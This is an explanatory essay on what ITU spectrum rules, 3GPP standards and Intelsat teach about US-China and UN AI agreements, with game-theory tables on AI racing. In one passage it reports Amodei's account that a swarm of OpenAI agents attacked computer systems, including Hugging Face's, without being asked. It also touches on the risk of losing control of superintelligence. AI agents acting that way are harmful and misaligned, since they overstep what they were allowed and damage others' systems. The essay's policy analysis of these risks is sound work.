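# What international spectrum and mobile standards coordination teaches about global AI agreements

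## What do telecom bodies coordinate, and what would an AI agreement cover?

International telecommunications coordination is the system of treaties, technical standards and tests that lets radio stations, telephone networks and handsets from different countries connect with one another and avoid interference. It began with the telegraph in 1865 and now extends to satellites and mobile phones. States that distrust each other and companies that compete for the same customers take part in it, so some people who want international rules for artificial intelligence (AI) treat it as a precedent. One of them is Jovan Kurbalija, director of DiploFoundation, which works on digital diplomacy. In CircleID's *What Can We Learn From 160 Years of Tech Diplomacy at ITU?*, he concedes that history supplies no manual for present problems but argues that the telecom record gives a wider view of AI.

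### Spectrum and interference

Radio spectrum is the range of electromagnetic frequencies that can carry signals without wires. Frequency is measured in hertz, or oscillations per second, so an FM station at 100 megahertz transmits a wave that oscillates 100 million times a second. A receiver picks out a station by its frequency. When two transmitters within range use the same frequency, their waves add together at the antenna and an ordinary receiver cannot separate them. Drivers can hear this between two cities, when one station breaks in on another.

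Interference reduces how much data a digital link can carry. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that a channel can carry at most B log₂(1 + S/N) bits a second without error, where B is the width of the channel in hertz, S the power of the wanted signal and N the power of the noise. If the signal is a thousand times stronger than the noise, each hertz can carry up to about 10 bits a second. If a second transmitter's signal arrives at the same strength and the receiver treats it as noise, that limit falls to about 1 bit a second. This can happen without either operator intending harm, and because radio waves cross borders, the two operators may answer to different governments.

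Governments prevent interference between radio stations in two stages. An allocation opens a band of frequencies to a type of service. In Europe and Africa, for example, the international rules allocate 87.5 to 108 megahertz to broadcasting and the band immediately above to aircraft navigation. An assignment authorises one station to use one frequency, as when a regulator licenses a transmitter on a hill to broadcast at 98 megahertz. States agree on the international allocations, and each state then assigns frequencies to stations under its own authority.

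### Standards and testing

A clear channel is of little use unless the phone and the network follow the same procedures. A technical standard is a written specification that any manufacturer can build to. The 5G standard, for example, specifies the exact sequence of messages a phone uses to request a connection from a base station, the fixed radio equipment at the network's end. Shared standards allow interoperability, which means that products from different makers work together. A Samsung phone bought in Seoul can make calls in Madrid through base stations that Ericsson built.

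In conformance testing, a laboratory checks one product against the written requirements. Most 5G handsets, for example, must have a maximum transmitting power of 23 decibels relative to one milliwatt, about a fifth of a watt, usually within 2 decibels either way. The laboratory connects the phone to equipment that imitates a base station, commands it to transmit at full power, and measures its output. Both the requirement and its tolerance are numbers, and an instrument can check the phone against them.

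### Who does what

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. It is based in Geneva and works through three sectors. The Radiocommunication Sector deals with spectrum and satellite orbits and maintains the Radio Regulations, the binding treaty that sets which services may use which frequencies. Member states revise that treaty about every four years at a World Radiocommunication Conference. The Standardization Sector issues recommendations for networks, including the numbering plan that gives Britain the country code 44. These recommendations become binding only when a national law or a contract adopts them. The Development Sector helps poorer countries build networks and train regulators.

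Most mobile standards come from the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which has produced the specifications for 3G, 4G and 5G since 1998. Seven regional and national standards bodies own it jointly: ETSI for Europe, ATIS for North America, CCSA for China, TSDSI for India, TTA for South Korea, and ARIB and TTC for Japan. However, engineers whom companies send to its meetings do most of the drafting. Huawei and Ericsson employees, for example, sit in the same working groups and argue over the text.

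National regulators, such as the Federal Communications Commission in the United States and Ofcom in Britain, license stations and enforce the rules in their own countries. ITU texts use the word "administration" for whichever government body acts for a state under the Radio Regulations. Operators, such as Vodafone or China Mobile, hold licences and run networks. Vendors make the equipment, such as Nokia's base stations and Apple's phones.

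### From the telegraph to the *Titanic*

In the mid-nineteenth century, a telegram from Paris to Berlin stopped at each border, where a clerk copied it out for the next country's network. German states made the first agreements to exchange messages directly, and other European countries followed. On 17 May 1865, as CircleID recounts, twenty European states founded the International Telegraph Union, which was renamed the International Telecommunication Union in the 1930s.

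The Marconi company dominated the supply of radio equipment for ships and told its operators not to exchange messages with ships that used a rival's equipment. The Berlin radio convention of 1906 required coastal stations and ships to exchange messages whatever make of radio the other side used, which engineers would now call an interoperability rule. The United States signed the convention, but the Senate delayed acting on it for more than five years.

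The *Titanic* sank in April 1912, and Kurbalija credits the disaster with moving the United States to accept radio rules within months, after a decade of stalemate. But the Senate had approved the 1906 convention earlier that month, before the ship sailed. After the sinking, Congress passed domestic legislation, most importantly the Radio Act of August 1912, which required a federal licence for transmitting stations. The disaster therefore sped up and broadened American acceptance of radio rules, but the treaty had already been written. This matters for Kurbalija's further suggestion that AI may soon have a "Titanic moment" of its own.

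### Four kinds of AI agreement

No treaty yet governs advanced AI the way the Radio Regulations govern spectrum. The proposals under discussion fall into four kinds, and most concern "frontier" models, meaning the most capable models at a given time.

One kind of agreement would cover compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, measured in arithmetic operations or in chips. States could agree to cap it, or only to make developers report it. The European Union's AI Act takes the reporting approach. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and it requires the developer to notify the European Commission. Between the United States and China, the existing limits are American export controls. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters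 report, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence in November was the second-tier H200. In the same week, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten access further, including access to chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. These measures limit compute, but one rival imposes them on the other, unlike an allocation that both have voted for.

A second kind would cover evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluation might test whether a model can break into a computer network or help a novice make a pathogen. Under a shared scheme, countries would run the same tests or accept one another's results. So far the detailed proposals are domestic. At the end of November, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an outline for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).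 *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes its five principles. Under this outline, government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would have to test frontier models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could then block a commercial release, and even training or use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Each company would also have to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly the access of an employee.

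Common safety standards, the third kind, would specify how every developer must protect a model from theft, what it must assess before training begins, and when it must report an accident. Amodei's outline would also require companies to assess risks each time they start to train a frontier model or deploy one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. The existing American arrangement is a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) Amodei objects to relying on such promises, arguing that a single company's defection would be enough to endanger the public.

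The fourth is an agreed slower pace of development. "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, brought the idea to wide attention. It made the fairly modest request that the US government help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary. A day later, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among those who had signed. By 2 August, Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

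In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. The essay proposed three steps. First, companies would accept embedded evaluators so that outsiders could verify any promise about pace. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, though some forms of these limits would need government help to be lawful. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones to the extent that they could verify compliance.

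Pacing in this sense stops short of a pause, which Amodei calls infeasible and undesirable. The November outline suggests a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to improve its successors, and a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Anthropic has chosen to apply a version of these measures to itself, and can reverse that choice. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait at least six weeks before it starts training its next model, and that it has an experimental 14-day wait before any model that advances the frontier may contribute to research on more capable ones.

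### The diplomacy in December 2026

The broadest forum is the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A General Assembly resolution established it, and it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Before the meeting, the United Nations (2026) described it as a place to discuss cooperation and share good practice, co-chaired by El Salvador and Estonia. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers.

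The outcome was a summary by the two chairs, which records the discussion and commits no government to anything. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence". The first was that AI holds promise for development but carries risks that countries must weigh. The second was that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can build, govern and benefit from AI. Human rights and the protection of children also recurred. Much of this is closer to the work of the ITU's Development Sector than to a treaty on frontier models.

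Talks between the United States and China are narrower and have moved faster. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) notes that the two governments agreed to start discussions on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May. The first dialogue took place during trade negotiations in September, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two sides announced a channel for warning each other of AI incidents and a standing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except that one refers to "super intelligence" and the other to AI. Such a channel needs a trigger and staff on both sides. As late as 17 November,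 EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

Two days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. That is a real commitment if it holds, but it falls outside all four kinds of agreement described above. The leaders disagreed about those. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, listed AI chips and export controls among the big disputes still open. The two presidents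 are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Chip restrictions may be the harder obstacle. Amodei's plan asks China to coordinate on safety while asking Washington to keep denying China advanced chips. Beijing read the September essay in that light, and *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes the commerce ministry's response. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues more generally, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), that China will refuse any pacing deal that fixes it permanently in second place, so Washington will have to threaten trade restrictions to get one that binds both sides.

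Telecom negotiators have faced rivalry too, but the technology made agreement somewhat easier. Two stations on the same frequency disrupt each other's signals, a phone that no network will accept is nearly worthless, and a laboratory can measure transmitting power to within a known margin. Frontier models don't interfere with each other when they run at the same time. A company can train and sell one without a rival's cooperation, and there is no agreed unit for how dangerous it is. Which telecom mechanisms depend on these features of radio and phones, and which could work without them?

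## Why do rivals accept shared technical rules, and does the reason hold for AI?

In 1991 the American political scientist Stephen Krasner asked why states that distrust each other follow common rules for radio and telephones. He thought that other scholars, who explained international cooperation mainly as a remedy for mistrust, had missed what communications negotiators fought over. In their account, states would all gain from an agreement but hold back because each fears that the others will cheat, so they create institutions to monitor compliance.

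### Krasner's argument

He starts from the premise that all states lose if they fail to coordinate, because their stations interfere and their telephone networks can't exchange calls. But states can usually coordinate in more than one way. For example, giving a band to either broadcasters or aircraft would end the interference. Economists call an arrangement efficient, or say that it lies on the "Pareto frontier", when no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. States disagree about which efficient arrangement to choose because they have different industries and armies to serve.

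Once states have agreed on frequencies, they have little reason to cheat secretly, because a state that quietly moves its stations off those frequencies brings back the interference it wanted to avoid. Krasner concludes that the hard part is deciding who gets what, and that power determines the outcome. A powerful state can keep others out of the negotiation, or build its own system first so that latecomers must join it or operate alone. It can also use threats and payments to change what the others stand to gain, and if it needs the agreement less than they do, it can threaten to walk away.

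Krasner compared four areas of communications and found that two, spectrum allocation and telephony, had a "regime", a set of principles, rules and procedures that states accept in one area of policy. Spectrum allocation caused little conflict until the 1970s, because states mainly wanted to keep their stations from interfering with each other. Then developing countries, which owned few transmitters, objected that richer countries had already taken the best frequencies and satellite positions. Each developing country had a vote in the ITU, so the richer ones could not simply ignore them. In telephony, national monopolies had long agreed on how to connect international calls and share the revenue. This arrangement came under strain in the 1980s, when new technology and American deregulation gave some countries a reason to want different rules and the means to press for them.

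The other two areas had no regime. In radio broadcasting, Western stations transmitted programmes into the Soviet bloc and Soviet transmitters jammed them. The two sides disagreed in principle about whether a government may keep foreign broadcasts out. In remote sensing, which means observing the Earth from satellites, some countries wanted a right of consent before others photographed their territory or passed on the pictures. The United States had the best satellites and needed nothing from the countries they photographed, so it carried on without their consent. Krasner argues that when states disagree on principles and power is very unequal, the stronger states do as they please.

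Frontier AI resembles remote sensing in that a country with leading developers can train a model without anyone else's permission. Krasner's reasoning implies that weaker states should not expect a regime for frontier AI just because they want one. The United States and China are closer in strength, which leaves more room for a deal between them if there is an outcome both want to avoid.

Krasner's critics reply that power is only part of the explanation. Robert Keohane, who had developed much of the theory that Krasner was attacking, points out in *Stephen Krasner* (2010) that Krasner's 1991 article conceded that the two accounts were logically compatible, so the quarrel was about emphasis. Institutions inform states about what others are doing and the likely effects of an action. They can also redistribute power, as the ITU's voting rule did when it gave countries with little technology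 a say over spectrum.

Regimes also tend to outlast the balance of power that produced them. In *Regimes as Links Between States*, Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1997) conclude that a regime's members, even collectively, find it hard to discard rules that have become inconvenient, though they note that few studies had yet examined why.

Rivals also accept spectrum rules partly because engineers in every country agree on what happens when two nearby stations use the same frequency. Governments have no comparable consensus on whether an advanced AI system could escape human control, and what they believe about this determines what kind of bargaining problem they face.

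### Which agreements enforce themselves?

Game theorists describe such problems with tables like those below, where A and B are two states. Each cell shows A's payoff and then B's, and higher numbers are better. An outcome is stable, or a "Nash equilibrium", if neither state could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose first that the two states must each adopt a technical standard, and that each has one of its own.

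| Choosing a standard | B uses A's standard | B uses B's standard |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's standard** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses B's standard** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

Both outcomes with a shared standard are stable. If everyone uses A's standard, B would prefer that everyone used B's, but switching alone would cut B's payoff from 2 to 1. The agreement is therefore self-enforcing, so nobody needs to inspect anything. Krasner describes communications this way, and the dispute over 3G mobile standards largely fit this pattern.

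The danger comes before the agreement, when each side holds out for its preferred standard. The game has a third equilibrium, in which each side insists on its own standard two times in three. They then choose different standards five times in nine, and each side's average payoff is about 1.67, less than it would get by accepting the other's standard at the start.

Now suppose that the two states are deciding whether to hold back a dangerous technology. One possibility is a prisoner's dilemma.

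| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing gives A one more point than restraint, whether B restrains (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). The same holds for B, so both race and get 2, although mutual restraint would give each of them 3. A promise of restraint is not self-enforcing, because each side gains by breaking it.

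Restraint can still hold if the two sides face the choice repeatedly and each can see what the other did last time. Suppose B responds to any cheating by racing in every later round. A would gain one point now by cheating but lose one point in each of those later rounds. Restraint is then at least as good for A if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. In a single round, a penalty can also deter cheating if its size multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds one point. Both remedies depend on detection, and the threat of retaliation also fails if one successful race could decide the contest permanently, as many advocates of racing to superintelligence believe it would.

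A small change to the payoffs produces an assurance game, also known as a trust dilemma or stag hunt.

| Assurance game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here mutual restraint is the best outcome for both sides, and neither gains by breaking it. A mutual race is also stable, because a side that restrains itself alone gets its worst outcome. If A thinks that B will restrain itself with probability *p*, restraint is worth 1 + 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2 + *p*, so A should restrain itself when *p* is above one half. The agreement is self-enforcing as long as each side thinks the other is more likely than not to restrain itself.

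How confident a state must be that its rival will hold back depends on the stakes. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assigns each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but its text describes the game this way.) With those payoffs, *p*, the probability that the rival holds back, need only exceed one ninth. The paper therefore argues that inspections could be far from perfect and still keep two frightened states from racing.

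### Why people disagree about the AI race

The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game differ mainly in whether a side does better by racing while the other holds back than it does when both hold back. For AI, the answer depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of its AI, how bad that would be, and how much winning is worth, so people who disagree about these things will assign different payoffs.

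Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have treated the race as a prisoner's dilemma (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*). Katzke and Futerman argue that the racers' own assumptions lead to the assurance game instead. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a nuclear-armed rival has reason to attack the project before it is finished. A system able to defeat a superpower would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, whoever commanded it could overturn the political order at home, which would defeat the purpose of racing to protect democracy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, rank the outcomes in the same order as the assurance table above once they count such dangers.

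The argument holds only for a government that accepts the risk estimates, and even a worried government may race. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if Washington does not. If Washington considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it will build. If inspections convinced Washington that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10 per cent, the same arithmetic would reverse the choice.

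Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make the dependence on risk explicit. In their model two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. The model measures the cost of catastrophe in units of a safe victory, so a cost of 2 means that catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the formulas give these results:

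| Cost of catastrophe | What a state does |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Races whatever the other does |
| From about 1.6 to 8.9 | Pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races otherwise |
| Above about 8.9 | Pauses whatever the other does |

The middle row is an assurance game. Two governments would race if the cost were 1.5 but could keep a bargain if it were 2.

Unequal capabilities make agreement harder. A state with an 80 per cent chance of winning when both behave alike prefers a mutual pause at almost any level of harm from a catastrophe, but the state that is behind prefers one only when that level passes about 3.1. This supports the worry, which Salib raised about China, that a state will refuse a deal that keeps it in second place.

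Pausing may look better in the model than it would be in practice, because in the model a state that pauses can still win, and if it does, it runs no risk of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are coming to see the danger as greater, and cite opinion polls, open letters and the new AI safety institutes. These show that concern has grown, but they don't measure how a president weighs catastrophe against victory. Trump's opposition to global AI rules in November 2026 suggests that at least one government has not moved into the middle row.

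That may be enough to prevent restraint. If A faces the prisoner's dilemma and B the assurance game, A will race whatever B does, and B's best reply is to race too. A treaty therefore requires persuading the less worried government, not just reassuring the more worried one.

Because so much depends on the estimates, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, has sliders for readers to set their own probability of doom. It opposes the view of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote in 2024 that an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful". *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds more cautiously that adding the risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

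### Five conditions for a durable agreement

The tables and Krasner's cases suggest five conditions under which rivals are likely to keep to shared technical rules.

A state that abandons a shared technical standard on its own harms itself, and no other form of enforcement takes less effort. Radio largely works this way. But a developer that abandons an AI safety agreement doesn't automatically lose anything, so states would have to penalize it, for instance by closing their markets to it.

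*A breach of spectrum rules is visible to those it hurts.* Retaliation and trust depend on each side knowing what the other has done. A broadcaster notices when another station interferes with its signal, even if finding the source takes work. But a state may not notice that a rival has secretly trained a forbidden model until the rival uses it.

*Compliance is measurable.* Suspicion alone can't settle a dispute, because the accused state can deny everything. Radio has agreed units for measuring compliance. There are no agreed units for how dangerous an AI model is, though the number of operations in a training run can at least be counted.

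*Checking does not expose vital secrets.* The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman draw on, argue that arms control is rare mainly because checking often does expose such secrets. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show compliance, but if it reveals enough to endanger the inspected state, that state may prefer an arms race. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the problem is worst when civilian and military uses look alike and the technology is used throughout the economy. Radio monitoring often avoids the problem because a receiver in one country can pick up a transmitter in another without anyone entering the site.

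General-purpose AI does poorly on both of Vaynman and Volpe's criteria. Katzke and Futerman agree, and expect arms control for AI in general to fail. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because developing it would take enormous data centres that satellites can see and that states could keep separate from military computing. They admit this would change if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Satellite pictures also can't show what a data centre is computing, so their hope also depends on other checks, such as outside auditors and controls built into chips.

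*Rules can be revised as fast as the technology changes.* Krasner found that new technology repeatedly upset settled bargains because it changed what states wanted and what they could do without each other. International negotiation is slow. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) notes that 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26 per cent tariff cut in 1947, while 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut in the round that began in 1986. A treaty revision about every four years is enough for radio, partly because equipment stays in use for a long time, but a limit written for one year's AI models may be obsolete the next.

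An agreement need not meet all five conditions equally well. Weak inspections may be enough if members would lose enough by leaving, but an agreement that members can leave without losing anything needs much better inspections.

### Testing the published analogies

Several writers have proposed specific telecom arrangements as models for AI governance. Bruno Galmar worked as an engineer on 3G phones from 2003 to 2005 and now teaches introductory AI at a university in Taiwan. His *Achieving Global AI Governance* cites 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile standards, as proof that global governance of a technology can work, and suggests that 3GPP's member bodies could lead some technical standardisation for AI.

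The analogy holds where AI products have to connect. If AI agents from different companies need to exchange messages, a company that departs from the common format loses customers, as it would with a mobile standard. The analogy is much weaker for safety. A developer that skips an expensive safety test can keep its customers, and may gain some by releasing its model first.

Galmar gives further evidence against his own model. He recalls reading specifications that would let a user keep watching a video while moving between networks, but no documents on what constant use might do to people, and phone addiction came later. 3GPP was very good at helping a technology spread, but deciding whether it should spread is a different task.

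William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes a different kind of precedent, a jointly owned organisation that builds the technology itself. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. Members put in capital, paid for what they used, and received a return along with access to the technical information. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system.

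Each country's share of the votes depended on its expected use. The United States began with 60.1 per cent, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5 per cent, so nothing could pass without it. But the most important decisions needed a further 12.5 per cent from other countries. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 per cent, so the United States also needed some European votes. On certain matters, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days of deadlock, so Europe could not block them indefinitely.

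Intelsat's founders reached agreement within two years of the American law that began the process, partly because they put off the hardest questions. The 1964 arrangements were explicitly interim. The permanent ones, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent and led to COMSAT's removal as manager. By then Intelsat had global coverage, which it achieved in time to carry the 1969 moon landing.

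MacAskill and Hadshar present Intelsat as a proof of concept. It shows that a dominant country may share control to gain partners and legitimacy, but it is much weaker evidence about how rivals behave. The United States deliberately negotiated with a small group of allies, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would cause delay, and the Soviet Union launched a competing system in 1971. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that including China in an AI project could reduce racing and the risk of war, but they consider a small group of allies far more feasible. They also note that AI matters more to armed forces than communications satellites did, which makes sharing the technology harder. An AI project modelled on Intelsat and limited to allies could therefore leave the main rivals still racing each other.

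Intelsat's later history supports the case for making it hard to leave. The Europeans had considered a rival system in the 1960s but lacked the technology. Many people also thought competition made no sense because, as the Cato Institute's *Lost in Space* explains, satellites were expensive to launch but adding users cost little. Once domestic satellites, regional satellites and fibre-optic cables offered alternatives, support declined, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

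*From “Open Skies” to Traffic Jams in 12 GHz* (Hazlett, Guo and Honig, 2023) describes American satellite progress under COMSAT as sluggish until the government opened the domestic market to new entrants in the 1970s. Slow progress is a drawback of the COMSAT model for anyone who wants AI quickly, but possibly an advantage for those who want it developed more slowly.

*Past Debates Over Satellite Broadcasting Hold Lessons for Dialogues on AI* (Schoemaker, 2026) describes a failure as a warning for AI. In the 1970s and 1980s, developing countries sought a "New World Information and Communication Order" that would reduce their dependence on foreign news agencies and satellites. The Reagan administration, backed by American media companies, called it a threat to press freedom and in 1984 withdrew the United States from UNESCO, the UN body at the centre of the debate. Britain followed in 1985.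 Schoemaker blames the distribution of power and the decision to pursue the new order through a single intergovernmental forum, which powerful opponents could capture or abandon. For AI, Schoemaker proposes a dense network of forums in which companies, experts and citizens take part alongside governments.

The point about power fits Krasner's account of broadcasting well. The point about the single forum is less convincing, because the United States remained in the ITU, which was also a single intergovernmental forum that gave developing countries equal votes. The United States could leave UNESCO and lose little, but its satellites and ships still depended on the ITU's frequency rules. More AI forums would give weaker countries more places to speak, without giving the strongest country a reason to act on what they said.

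Cihon and colleagues examine more generally whether to have one body or several. A central institution can concentrate authority, spare poorer countries the expense of attending many meetings, and prevent contradictory rules. For example, when separate treaties governed the ozone layer and the climate, the ozone treaty encouraged the use of chemicals that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. But a central institution is slow to create, may adapt badly, and must choose between strict rules and wide membership. Having several bodies also allows "forum shopping", in which a state takes its case to whichever body suits it. This can break a deadlock or help a powerful state avoid a strict rule.

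They take neither side, and warn that a badly designed central body could be worse than none. They also suggest that the debate over structure may not matter if the real obstacle is that the leading powers don't want to be bound. One option they discuss is to split off narrow agreements that those powers might accept one at a time. Telecommunications now divides work in a similar way between the ITU and 3GPP.

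## How do countries divide up the radio spectrum?

The ITU's part of that work is based on the Radio Regulations, which date back to the Berlin convention of 1906. Their central table divides the spectrum from 8.3 kilohertz to 275 gigahertz (a gigahertz is a billion hertz) into bands and lists the services, such as broadcasting or mobile communication, that may use each one.

### Regions, ranks and footnotes

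The table has three columns, one for each radio region. Region 1 covers Europe, Africa, most of the Middle East and the former Soviet Union. Region 2 covers the Americas, and Region 3 covers Oceania and the rest of Asia. A band can serve different purposes in different regions because a television transmitter in Brazil can't interfere with one in Japan.

Services that share a band are ranked as primary or secondary. A station in a secondary service must not cause harmful interference to a primary one, even one that starts up later, and has no right to complain about interference from it. In 2023, for example, member states gave a secondary allocation between 40 and 50 megahertz to satellites that use radar to study polar ice sheets, so the satellites may operate only if they don't disturb the band's primary users.

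Footnotes then adjust the table for particular countries or add conditions. Watson's *WRC-23 dossier updated with outcomes* gives an example from the same conference, where footnotes identified 6425 to 7125 megahertz for mobile broadband in Region 1 but only the top 100 megahertz of that range in Region 3. "Identifying" a band shows manufacturers where to expect a market, but it doesn't require any country to use the band that way. Footnotes make agreement easier because a government that can't accept the general rule may settle for an exception. However, each exception makes it harder to sell one device everywhere.

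A state may assign a frequency contrary to the table if the station causes no harmful interference to stations that follow the rules and claims no protection from interference by them. The treaty therefore controls what a country does to its neighbours much more tightly than what it does at home. That works for radio because signals weaken with distance, but a dangerous AI model would be harder to confine to the country that permitted it.

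### The four-year cycle

Grace Koh, who led the American delegation to the 2019 World Radiocommunication Conference, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that each conference sets the agenda for the next (Koh, 2026, *Written Testimony of Grace Koh*). A proposal that failed to get onto the 2027 agenda at the 2023 conference must normally wait until 2027 to seek a place on the following conference's agenda.

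Between conferences, engineers from governments and companies study whether proposed new uses would interfere with existing ones. Delegates compile the options at a preparatory meeting several months before the next conference. Meanwhile, governments build support for their proposals in six regional groups, which cover the Americas, Europe, Africa, the Arab states, the Asia-Pacific and a group of former Soviet states. The conference lasts about four weeks. The 2023 conference, WRC-23, drew more than 3,900 delegates from 163 states.

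Delegates can settle disputes by voting but rarely do, and they see a vote as a failure of diplomacy. Koh gives several reasons why they usually reach consensus: a majority vote can't stop physical interference, the next chance to decide is four years away, and with so many items open at once, a delegation can concede on one to gain on another. Seeking consensus also encourages brinkmanship. According to an opinion piece in Via Satellite, the regional groups now talk to each other too little beforehand, and the most critical issues are often settled only in the final days.

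At the end of the conference, delegations sign the Final Acts, which contain the revised treaty text. A state can attach a reservation, which limits or qualifies what it accepts. The United States usually does so to protect its own law. National regulators then have to write the changes into domestic rules.

According to Koh, technical studies show what is feasible and where the risks lie, but governments choose among the options based on their economic and security priorities. Engineers often can't agree on what the studies should assume. In December 2025, Mina reported in *Weekly Wrap* that studies of a possible 6G band at 4400 to 4800 megahertz had run into a disagreement over radio altimeters, the instruments that measure an aircraft's height above the ground.

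### The fight over 24 gigahertz

Water vapour gives off faint natural radiation at about 23.8 gigahertz. Weather satellites measure it with passive sensors, which only receive, and forecasters feed the readings into their models. The satellites can't switch to a quieter frequency, because the physics of the water molecule determines the frequency of the radiation. International rules therefore forbid transmissions between 23.6 and 24 gigahertz.

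Mobile companies wanted to run 5G just above the protected band, starting at 24.25 gigahertz. Every transmitter leaks a little power outside its own channel, so the dispute was over how much leakage to allow. Engineers state the limit in decibels relative to one watt (dBW), measured over any 200 megahertz of the protected band. Each 10-decibel reduction cuts the allowed power to a tenth.

The American regulator, the FCC, chose a limit equal to −20 dBW in 2017 and sold 2,904 licences in 2019 for about $2 billion. NOAA, which runs the American weather satellites, and NASA objected. Their two studies found that protecting forecasts would require a limit as strict as −52.4 dBW, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Spectrum Needs for Observations in Earth and Space Sciences* (2021). NOAA's acting head told Congress that under the FCC's limit, these sensors would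 lose about 77 per cent of their data and warnings of a hurricane's track would come two to three days later. The FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, replied that nobody had shown a validated study of harm. The committee's chairwoman asked Pai for the FCC's own technical analysis and received no answer.

Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that the U.S. agencies involved never agreed on key technical contributions for the 2019 World Radiocommunication Conference (WRC-19). The United States therefore went to the conference without an agreed technical basis for its position.

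The FCC's *Modifying Emissions Limits* (2024) lists the limits the conference adopted and the stricter ones scientists preferred. The table compares them for base stations and converts each to microwatts (millionths of a watt).

| Limit on leakage from a base station | dBW | Microwatts |
|---|---|---|
| FCC rule of 2017 | −20 | 10,000 |
| WRC-19, at first | −33 | 500 |
| WRC-19, for equipment that enters use after 1 September 2027 | −39 | 126 |
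| European Commission | −42 | 63 |
| NOAA and NASA studies | −52.4 | 5.8 |
| World Meteorological Organization | −55 | 3.2 |

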